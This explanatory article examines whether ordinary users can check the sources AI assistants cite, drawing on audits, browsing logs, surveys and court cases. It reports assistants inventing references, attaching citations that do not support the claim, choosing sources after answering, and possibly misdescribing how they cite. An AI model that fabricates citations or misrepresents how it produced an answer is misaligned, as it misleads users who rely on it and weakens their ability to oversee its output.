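# Can ordinary users verify the sources an AI assistant cites?

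## What a citation in an AI answer is and what checking it involves

Many answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini include links to web pages. A citation is a link or reference that an AI answer attaches to a claim as evidence for it. It may appear right after the claim as a number or an icon, in a list below the answer, or in a side panel. The companies behind the assistants warn that answers can be wrong and ask users to check them. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the help page for the AI summaries in Google's search results, advises users to click the supporting links and confirm important information in more than one place. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated citations and references to non-existent sources among the errors ChatGPT can produce.

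Part of the work of catching errors therefore falls to ordinary users, meaning people with no professional training in fact-checking and no expertise in the question asked. (Somebody who already knew the subject would have had less reason to ask.)

Links in an AI answer serve a different purpose from links in search results. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that a search engine leaves readers to find the answer on the linked websites, and so hands the question of trust to those websites. An assistant composes the answer and selects references to support it. Search users usually have to open a link to learn much, but for someone who already has an answer from an assistant, opening a link is extra work.

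Not every link near an answer is a citation. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the links may lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", and some responses have no links. A related page can be good background reading and still contain nothing that supports the claim beside it.

### How citations get attached to an answer

AI assistants run on large language models, which generate text based on patterns in their training data. A citation can get into an answer in three main ways. The model can search first and write from the results, it can write first and have software match links to the draft, or it can generate a reference from its training without looking anything up.

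Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed the field in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and found that searching first is the most common design in the research literature. Google's documentation for developers sets out the steps for Gemini. The model determines whether a web search could improve the answer and, if so, generates one or more search queries and runs them. The queries can differ from the question. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model then processes the results and writes an answer, which comes back with annotations. Each annotation links a stretch of the answer, marked by its start and end character positions, to a web address. In Google's example, the model is asked who won the 2024 European football championship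 and writes two sentences. One annotation links the sentence about Spain beating England to Al Jazeera, and another links the sentence about Spain's record fourth title to UEFA, the sport's European governing body.

Because these addresses come from a search, they should lead to pages that exist, or at least did when the search ran, but the answer can still be wrong for other reasons. Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* mentions misunderstood questions, badly chosen pages and sources mixed up with one another. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, add an easily overlooked case in which the model accurately reports a page that is false, so the answer is wrong even though the citation is correct. They also describe answers with several citations on minor points and none on the fact the user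 asked for.

A model that searches for documents does not necessarily base its answer on them. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for a model that answers from its training and then picks a retrieved document that seems to fit. In their example, the question is what the capital of Germany is, and one retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital while another states that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that learned the answer in training may cite either, because both mention Berlin. A reader who opens the night-life page will see that it does not support the answer. If the model cites the other page instead, the reader will find the claim confirmed but cannot tell whether the answer came from there.

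*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that produce text and citations in one pass from systems that draft an answer first and attach or verify citations afterwards. In the second design, a linked page may not be one the model used to write the answer. Gemini's "double-check" button, as Google described it in 2024, worked this way. It ran a search on statements in a finished response and highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content. Google warned that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used". *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) also covers systems that use the retrieved pages to edit the draft.

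If an assistant writes a claim first and looks for a source afterwards, the claim may be out of date or false, and the search will look for pages that resemble it anyway. Many false claims are repeated on the web, so a match may show only that someone else has written the same thing. A looser match produces a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim.

Some products combine the two designs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a research tool in which several AI agents search the web and a lead agent combines their findings into a report. A separate citation agent then reads the documents and the report to decide where the references should go. The report is based on a search, but if a sentence no longer matches the findings behind it, the citation agent can still cite the closest passage.

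When a model answers without searching, it can draw only on its training. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) calls this model-based attribution, in contrast to retrieval. Invented references come mainly from this kind of citation, because the model can generate a plausible author, title and journal whether or not the article exists. Wallat and colleagues associate such inventions especially with early versions of ChatGPT and consider them relatively easy to spot. It is harder to notice when the model cites a real article for a claim the article does not contain, which can also happen here because the model writes without access to the article's text.

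Users mostly cannot see how a citation was produced, and they cannot rely on the assistant to tell them. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) explains why the answer itself gives no clue either. A model may answer a question about drug interactions from training and then cite a document that happens to confirm the answer, and the text can be identical to what it would have written after using the document. This does little harm for that one claim, since the document does confirm it. But a reader who has found one good citation may conclude that the model worked from that document throughout and trust the rest of the answer accordingly, which is unjustified if the model attached the citation afterwards.

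### The four checks

A citation can lead to a real page and still mislead. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways this happens: the answer may distort the page, the page may be the wrong type of source for the subject, or its purpose may conflict with what the user wants to know. Checking a citation therefore involves looking for these three problems as well as confirming that the page exists, and the four tasks differ a good deal in difficulty.

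An existence check means finding out whether the cited source exists and opens. Following a link takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. If the answer gives only an author and a title, the user has to search for the title and compare the details, because an invented reference can combine a real author with an article that author never wrote. A dead link may only mean that the publisher moved the page, and a paywall may let the user confirm that an article exists but prevent further checking.

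A support check means finding out whether the source contains what the answer attributes to it. First, the user has to work out which claim the citation supports, which can be hard. Wallat and colleagues show an answer in which a citation is attached only to the word "novel". Second, the user has to find the relevant passage. Anthropic offers developers a feature that splits supplied documents into sentences so that a citation can point to the exact one, but a user given only a link to a forty-page report has to search it. Third, the user has to compare the passage with the claim. Seo and colleagues describe answers that drop a critical qualifier, reverse the direction of a finding, or attach a claim to a context that changes its meaning. Careful reading is usually enough to notice such errors in a news story, but with a clinical trial or a court ruling the user also needs some of the vocabulary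 and an idea of which part of the document to look at. Lisa Adriani, answering questions for Quinnipiac University's library, recommends reading the full text of cited works and, for scientific or medical claims, going to the original study. This is good advice, but it can lengthen the check from a minute to an hour.

A source check means finding out who is behind a source and whether it can be trusted on the question being asked. Seo and colleagues note that a personal blog may be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but unsuitable for a medical one. Since the owners of a page decide what it discloses about them, the user often has to look elsewhere, which fact-checkers call lateral reading. It helps to know which institutions are respected in a field and who funds them. The check takes a moment for a national health agency but can take much longer for an unfamiliar institute with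 a respectable name.

Checking completeness means finding out whether the answer leaves out important evidence. Missing evidence has no citation to click, so the user has to start a new search, know roughly what kinds of evidence might exist, and judge when they have looked enough. An expert does part of this from memory. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two reasons why omissions can arise without any error in the citations. If most of the web takes one side, the answer may reflect that imbalance. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. For example, asking why an iguana is a good pet may bring a different answer from asking why it isn't.

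### One invented answer, four results

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has a sore knee and takes a blood thinner, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. She asks an assistant whether corvane, a herbal supplement invented for this example, would be good for her. The assistant replies that corvane reduces knee pain and is safe to take with blood thinners, and it gives one link at the end.

The link opens an article in a medical journal, with named authors and a date, so the citation passes the existence check within seconds.

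According to the article's summary, ninety people took either corvane or a dummy pill for twelve weeks, and those on corvane reported less pain. That supports the first half of the answer, but the summary contains nothing about blood thinners. Four pages later, the researchers list the people they excluded from the trial, including everyone taking a blood thinner. The trial therefore cannot show that the combination is safe, and the citation fails the support check on the claim that matters most to this reader. To see this, she has to read past the summary and understand what the exclusions imply. If she stops at the pain result, she will believe the citation passed.

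The source check goes better, since the journal uses expert reviewers and the researchers work at a university hospital. According to a note at the end, the maker of corvane supplied the capsules for free. She has to decide how much that matters, but she could reasonably accept the article as a trustworthy report of one small trial.

Since then, two larger trials have found corvane no better than a dummy pill, and the national drug regulator has warned that it increases bleeding in people on blood thinners. The answer mentions neither, so it fails the completeness check. Reading the cited article carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the article is older than the warning. She could find the warning if she thought to search for corvane together with the name of her drug. A pharmacist might well know about it already.

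### When user checking counts as oversight

User checking works as oversight if it catches enough of an assistant's errors that people can rely on it. The share it must catch depends on the stakes. A missed error about a film's release date does little harm, but one about a blood thinner may put someone in hospital.

There is a good case for relying on users to check citations, because they need no access to the model. Van Dort and Heuss argue that auditing the output is not enough and that auditors must examine the computation behind it. This takes specialist tools and access to a model's internal workings, which the makers of the leading assistants do not give the public. Examining the computation would also show how the citation came about, but the woman with the sore knee wants to know whether corvane is safe, and for that she needs documents she can read. Anyone can try to check those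 documents when the answer matters, without asking permission or trusting the developer. A company's own accuracy figures depend on its honesty and methods, whereas two strangers can open the same public page and compare it with the same sentence. However, van Dort and Heuss also note that the promise of verification matters most to people who depend on AI for information and lack the expertise to assess the underlying documents.

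For the arrangement to work, users have to do three things. They must look at the evidence, recognise an error when it is there, and then act on what they have found. The first two determine the catch rate, the share of all wrong claims that users both examine and recognise as wrong:

catch rate = share of wrong claims examined × share of those recognised as wrong

For illustration, if users examined half of all wrong claims and recognised half of those as wrong, they would catch a quarter. A single figure for recognition also obscures large differences, because a dead link is much easier to notice than a missing warning from a regulator. Users also have to recognise when a claim is right, since a user who rejected every answer would catch every error but get no use out of the assistant.

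Acting can mean protecting oneself or correcting the system for others. The woman can protect herself by leaving the corvane in the shop. If she takes it anyway, she has accepted a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance. Even if she leaves it, the next person who asks may get the same reply. To correct the system, she has to report the error, and someone at the company has to trace the cause and fix it. On its help page, Google tells readers to check the links for their own sake and to send feedback that helps improve AI Overviews "for everyone". The button for reporting a bad overview also sends Google the user's latest query and its search results. In its 2025 account of the product, Google writes that it looks for solutions that help a broad range of similar searches, not just one query.

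Checking citations for self-protection helps only the people who catch the error, so nearly everyone has to be good at it. Correction could work with far fewer. If a thousand people receive the same false statement, one clear report may be enough to get it fixed, although the other 999 will have been misled in the meantime. This advantage is weaker with AI assistants, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and each report may concern a slightly different text. Correction also loses part of the appeal of user checking. Anyone can compare a claim with a public page, but a user who reports an error has to trust the developer to read the report and act on it.

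## How often AI citations are wrong, and in what ways

The broadest evidence on how often AI citations are wrong comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues collected in March and April 2026. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. The communities cover subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance, programming and bicycle repair. They were chosen because good answers take expertise and companies could gain from slanted ones, so trustworthy sources may be harder to find for these questions than for most.

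The researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with web search switched on and no instructions about what or how to cite. They then tried to download every cited page. This left 761,495 citations that they could score, each linking a question, a passage from the answer and the text of the page. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, did the classifying. Every citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

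- Fidelity measures whether the page supports the passage, so it amounts to an automated support check. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability measures whether this type of publication is credible enough for the subject. On medicine, for example, an official institution gets a 5 and a blog gets a 1. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment measures whether the purpose of the page fits what the user wanted to know. A promotional page cited for a factual question gets a low score. 5.1% failed.

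In most of the 30.6% of citations that Seo and colleagues describe as distorting their sources, the claim wasn't on the cited page. The judge found nothing there to support the passage for 24.5% of all citations, and only loosely related material for another 6.1%. Passages that dropped an important qualifier (7.1%), or that reversed a finding or stated a cautious one as certain (1.1%), scored 3 or 4 and passed. Counting those as errors too brings the total to 38.8%. Confirming that a claim is missing is also tedious, because the user has to read the whole page.

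The suitability failures reflect the kinds of sources the models cited. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of the citations and companies 21.1%, while official institutions supplied 17.5% and research papers 8.8%. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages on medical, legal and financial subjects, compared with 21.1% for other subjects.

### Faithful quoting and good sources seldom come together

No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 cited few unsuitable sources, with 41.8% of its citations going to official institutions and only 5.3% to blogs and social media, but the linked page often did not support what it wrote. The pages Claude Haiku 4.5 cited mostly supported what it wrote, but 31.8% of them were blogs or social media.

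| Model | Scored citations per answer | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Answers with at least one failure of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
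| Sonar (Perplexity) | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 44.8% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku repeated a sentence from a fitness app's blog almost word for word. The citation got top marks for fidelity and the lowest for suitability. GPT-5 had the opposite problem when asked what share of people infected with Covid-19 had no significant illness. It cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an excellent source, for a percentage that does not appear on the page.

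Seo and colleagues suspect that the search systems behind the models cause much of the trade-off, because models from the same company cite similar types of source. Another, simpler reason may be that a blog post answering the exact question is easier to paraphrase than an official table, which needs interpretation.

The way the researchers split up the answers may also explain part of the gap. Anthropic and Google return the cited passage as separate data. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include a sentence the citation wasn't meant to cover. This can't explain all the differences, because the researchers used the same method for both Perplexity models and one failed nearly twice as often as the other. Seo and colleagues warn that the rankings could change within a quarter.

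Ouyang and Narechania found a similar split in July 2025, when they scored 1,517 references from nine assistants by hand. They gave each reference up to four points each for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose (the CRAAP criteria). ChatGPT had the highest average, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. Alibaba's Qwen had the second-highest score for authority but the lowest for relevance and accuracy. The scores are based on thirty questions and two people's judgement, so small differences between assistants mean little.

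In CiteTrace, the three kinds of citation failure are close to independent, so knowing that a citation passed one test tells the user very little about whether it would pass the others. The three failure rates were 30.6%, 27.1% and 5.1%. If the failures were fully independent, 0.42% of citations would fail all three tests, which matches the observed share. The published breakdown implies that about 53% of citations failed at least one test. A user who checked perfectly whether each source supported its claim, but checked nothing else, would therefore still accept about four in ten of the flawed citations. A user who checked only the type of source would accept about half.

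The more citations an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one fails. Claude Sonnet failed on fidelity for only 13.1% of its citations, but it gave so many that 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported passage. Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, but elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at up to 90%. Their results match the 96% figure, which is the share of answers from the worst model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, that contained at least one failed citation. The share for the best model was 71.3%. Because these percentages count answers rather than users, a user who asks several questions is even more likely to meet a bad citation.

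### How far to trust these figures

Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses. Forums and blogs were the hardest to download because many block automated visitors. They conclude that the true failure rates are higher than the measured ones. This is convincing for suitability, since forums and blogs score badly on medicine and law, but less convincing for fidelity, because a forum post that nobody could download may still support the claim.

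The AI judge agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 citations for each classification task, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). But the scoring is strict. In the Covid-19 example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of infected people did not die, and the judge scored this as fabricated because the number is not on the CDC page. The page does give estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of 0.6%, so the model's figure is correct and a reader could calculate it from the source.

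In another case, Grok correctly described the design of an image-recognition system but linked to a tutorial that lacks the details. CiteTrace thus measures how often a link fails to support an answer, which is different from how often the answer is wrong.

### Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report a much lower failure rate in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over forty days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sports, and collected 7,583 overviews. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared them with the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of the claims as lacking proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page contained the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

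Xu and colleagues' result differs from CiteTrace's partly because of method. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview has eight references. CiteTrace compares a passage only with the page linked to it, which is closer to what a user does after clicking. The 11% figure may still be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not check videos or social media posts. On the most generous assumption, that these supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

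The result also depends heavily on what people ask. In the same study, health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though this came from only 74 overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put the figure for health at 56.7% in September 2026 in *Does the Citation Matter?*. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set of realistic health conversations, many of them several sentences long. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

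Agnoli and colleagues attribute the difference to harder questions and a different checking model. They also scored longer statements, about seven per overview compared with thirteen claims in the other study, and one unsupported detail can make a long statement fail. Their checking model was stricter than people, so they corrected for this, but the corrected estimate has a wide range, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

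Another 20.8% of the statements were factual claims with no citation, so a user has no source to open. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although this pattern was weaker among short questions alone.

Better answers did not have better citations. Agnoli and colleagues used a second AI model to grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question, and found no relationship between these grades and the share of supported statements. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* in late 2025 and early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved to a newer model, but the share of correct answers that users could not verify through the links also rose, from 37% to 56%.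 Google said the study had "serious holes".

If Oumi's figures are roughly right, finding that the cited sources don't support an answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. About 51% of all answers would be correct but unsupported, and only 9% would be wrong. Even if every wrong answer was also unsupported, about 85% of the unsupported answers would be correct. In that case, a user who rejected every unsupported answer would avoid all the errors but also reject more than half of the overviews' correct answers.

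The doctors' criteria also provide a rare measure of what answers leave out. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers details such as key steps, caveats and warning signs. This standard is harsh for short summaries because the criteria were meant for somewhat longer chatbot answers. When the doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them.

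Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cite commercial health publishers more often, and academic and government sites less often, than Google's top five ordinary results, with small differences in credibility scores. Xu and colleagues found the cited websites more credible than the first page of ordinary results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three. The comparison with the top three is more relevant because people mostly read the top of the page, and it fits what Agnoli and colleagues found.

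### Audits of news and election answers

Journalists have run their own tests, usually scoring whole answers. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review).

In October 2025, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported a much larger audit, in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the summary in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, 20% had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in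 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC study earlier that year. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have a stake in the outcome, but they also know their own reporting well enough to notice when an answer misstates it.

More recent tests look at which outlets the assistants rely on. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political group. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the problem. Checking whether a cited page supports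 the answer would not reveal this problem, because a partisan site may contain exactly what the answer attributes to it.

Chatbots that cite sources incorrectly can still reject false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

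### References that lead nowhere

Invented references are the best-known citation error, partly because lawyers have submitted court filings that cite nonexistent cases. When web search is on, invented references are probably a small part of the problem. In CiteTrace, between 2.1% and 5.0% of the links from eight of the models were unreachable, compared with 14.4% and 15.5% for Google's two models.

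These percentages are best read as a rough upper limit on invented links, because real pages disappear too. For example, GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that was once correct, but the site had gone offline in June 2025.

All ten models in CiteTrace had search switched on, so the figures do not cover references that a model generates from training alone, which are more likely to be invented. A user who receives an author and a title without a link cannot take these figures as evidence that the reference is real.

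### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors get citations wrong as well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations and references in the medical literature. A "quotation" here is any claim an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the exact words. The review estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and 8.0% are seriously wrong, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. A minor error might be citing a source for 42 patients when it described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Error rates have not improved since researchers began measuring them in the 1980s.

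The 8.0% is the closest match to a fidelity failure in CiteTrace. The two Claude models failed about one and a half times as often as medical authors, and GPT-5 about five times as often. In Xu and colleagues' study, 9.6% of the claims in AI Overviews were either missing from the cited pages or contradicted by one, which is close to the medical authors' rate. The comparison is loose because people checked the medical quotations and AI models checked the AI answers, with different rules and on different subjects. Medical articles also go through editors and expert reviewers before publication, while AI answers reach users directly.

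An AI answer that accurately reports a medical article can also repeat the article's errors. To find such an error, the user would have to check the original study that the article cites.

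## How often users open the cited sources

Users can't see most of these errors unless they open the cited page. The best evidence on how often people do that comes from recordings of ordinary browsing, but it covers the AI summaries in Google's search results, not chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, used an app to log the pages 900 American adults visited in March 2025. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 12,593 of their searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to these results pages and an ordinary search result on 8%. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

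The 1% is approximate. The log contained web addresses but not what was on the screen, so Pew ran the same searches again in April and used the summaries that appeared then, with at most three cited links from each. It therefore missed some clicks on links further down, and some users may have seen a different summary or none at all. On the other hand, if a link appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. The tracking also covered only web browsers on registered personal devices, which leaves out apps and work computers (Pew Research Center, 2025). Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade publication PPC Land. Given these problems, the true rate could be several times higher than 1%, but it is unlikely to be as high as 30%.

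Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had better data because they could record what people saw. They paid 1,065 US adults to keep an extension in their desktop Chrome browser for two weeks in January and February 2026, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, removed AI Overviews for another, and sent the third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

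On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. They visited no outside website in 72% of searches with the overview, compared with 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper has nearly the same figures and shows a clear effect only for people looking for information, as opposed to a particular website or something to buy.

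These clicks could go to any result on the page, so they give only an upper limit on how often users checked a cited source. In 72% of searches with an overview, the user opened no result, cited or otherwise, and so didn't check the answer from that page. In about 18 of every 100 such searches, the user would have visited at least one outside website had there been no overview. When an overview is wrong, that visit may have been the user's best chance of noticing the error.

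The number of clicks on the overview's own links is less certain. In an article about the study, Agarwal and Sen put the share at about 8% of all clicks. That means people opened a cited link about three times per hundred overviews if "all clicks" covers only pages with an overview, or closer to ten times if it covers every results page. Both rates are higher than Pew's 1%, perhaps because the extension recorded every click, whereas Pew looked only at the next page a user visited.

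In AI Mode, which is more like a chat assistant, 30% of conversations led to at least one visit to an outside website. This is weak evidence that users check sources, because participants had to use AI Mode for every search, so even opening a website they already knew and wanted counted as a visit. Many people also dropped out or installed software to get around the restriction, so those who remained were probably not typical.

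### Why clicks are an imperfect measure of checking

People often click for reasons other than doubt. Somebody who asks for a good lentil soup and opens the link probably wants the full recipe. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which surveyed people in 27 countries and territories, 51% of those who click through from chatbots to news sources said they wanted more detail, the most common reason given. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about the source. Some clicks are therefore checks, but researchers cannot tell which ones from a browsing log.

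An earlier survey by the same institute also suggests that people often click to read more. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 46% of people who trust AI search answers said they always or often click the links, compared with 20% of people who distrust them. We would expect the reverse if people clicked mainly to check answers they doubted. But the Reuters Institute points out that people who click and find that the source matches the answer may come to trust AI answers more.

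It is equally unclear why a user doesn't open a source. Few people would bother to verify which actor played a minor character in an old film, and a user who half knew the answer already may recognise it as right. Others check the answer in other ways, such as by running a new search or asking a pharmacist.

The important number for oversight is how often users check answers that are wrong and that matter to them, and researchers can't get it from a log of all searches. If users were good at spotting doubtful answers, they could open 1% of links and still check a much larger share of the errors. That would require wrong answers to look different from right ones, but language models write both equally fluently.

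### A test with students judging accuracy

Ouyang and Narechania scored references themselves and also had 12 undergraduates put questions to the nine assistants. The students had a reason to check the sources because they were asked to judge how accurate the answers were. One question was why leaves change colour in autumn, and another was whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers gave no instructions about the references and recorded what the students did with the mouse.

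Click and hover rates for references stayed below 25% on all nine assistants. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 12% for clicks and 22% for hovers. Hovering can bring up a short preview of a source. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference, and most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5.

Ouyang and Narechania do not specify whether the 12% refers to answers or to individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the figure refers to references, the students opened about one per answer, which would be a respectable amount of checking. If it refers to answers, they opened no references for about seven out of eight answers.

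Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants or represent the public. University students may have more practice with references than most people. But the questions weren't their own and nothing depended on their answers, so they may have checked sources less than they would for a decision about their health or money.

### What people say they do

In surveys, people describe themselves as much more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

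These totals cover much more than opening citations. Respondents rated how often they take each of seven steps, including looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided, talking to a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it is. The first two were among the most common. The totals appear to combine all seven steps, so someone who occasionally mentions an AI answer to a friend may count as verifying.

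Other answers in the same survey suggest less diligence. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. Only 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject motivates them to double-check. This casts some doubt on the idea that people save their effort for the answers that matter, although respondents could choose several reasons and many chose a general wish for accuracy instead. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. One, a 23-year-old woman, said she clicks on sources but probably wouldn't if she were in a rush, because checking is extra work.

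In June and July 2025, the Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). Among those who had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, 33% said they always or often click the links in those answers, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. Nearly 40% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they always or often click, compared with 28% of people aged 55 and over.

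In a UK study by the polling company Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). These figures are far above the rate at which Pew's users actually clicked, even though publishers want to show that AI reduces their traffic and so have no reason to exaggerate them.

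Reeves also argues that people click less as they get used to AI. About a quarter of those who use AI Mode once a month finish their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. If so, users would check sources less as AI use grows. But a single survey can't establish that habit is the cause, because people who never felt much need to click may be the ones who became daily users.

### Why the surveys and the logs disagree

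Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Suppose a user sees fifty AI Overviews in a month, each with eight links, and opens one link to check a claim. This user has opened a source for 2% of the answers and 0.25% of the citations, but can truthfully say they sometimes verify AI answers. Pew's 1% and the 94.7% in the YouGov survey could therefore both be correct.

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of respondents who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to news sources, Press Gazette reports. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Among all respondents it was 4%, largely because only 9% use chatbots for news.

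The six-country survey is harder to reconcile with the logs. The Reuters Institute seems too generous in describing its results as broadly in line with web-tracking data. If the 33% who said they click "always" or "often" did so for only one AI answer in five, they alone would bring the opening rate to almost 7% of answers, compared with the 1% that Pew recorded.

The difference may partly come from how clicking was measured. People who search a lot may click less often than others, which would lower the rate per search but not the share of people who say they click. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary. But people probably also overestimate how often they click, either because they remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't, or because checking sounds responsible. The Reuters Institute itself warns about faulty memory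 and socially desirable answers. The Ipsos figures are even weaker evidence of behaviour, because Ipsos asked people what they expected to do.

The logs are better evidence of how often users click, while the surveys are more useful for learning about users' reasons and the checks they make elsewhere.

### Court filings with invented cases

All these figures cover both important and idle questions. Court filings provide evidence about people with strong reasons to check their sources. Anyone who cites a nonexistent case in court may damage their own side and have to pay a penalty, and a lawyer also risks professional discipline. They can avoid this by checking that the case exists.

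The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about citations and other material that AI has invented. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

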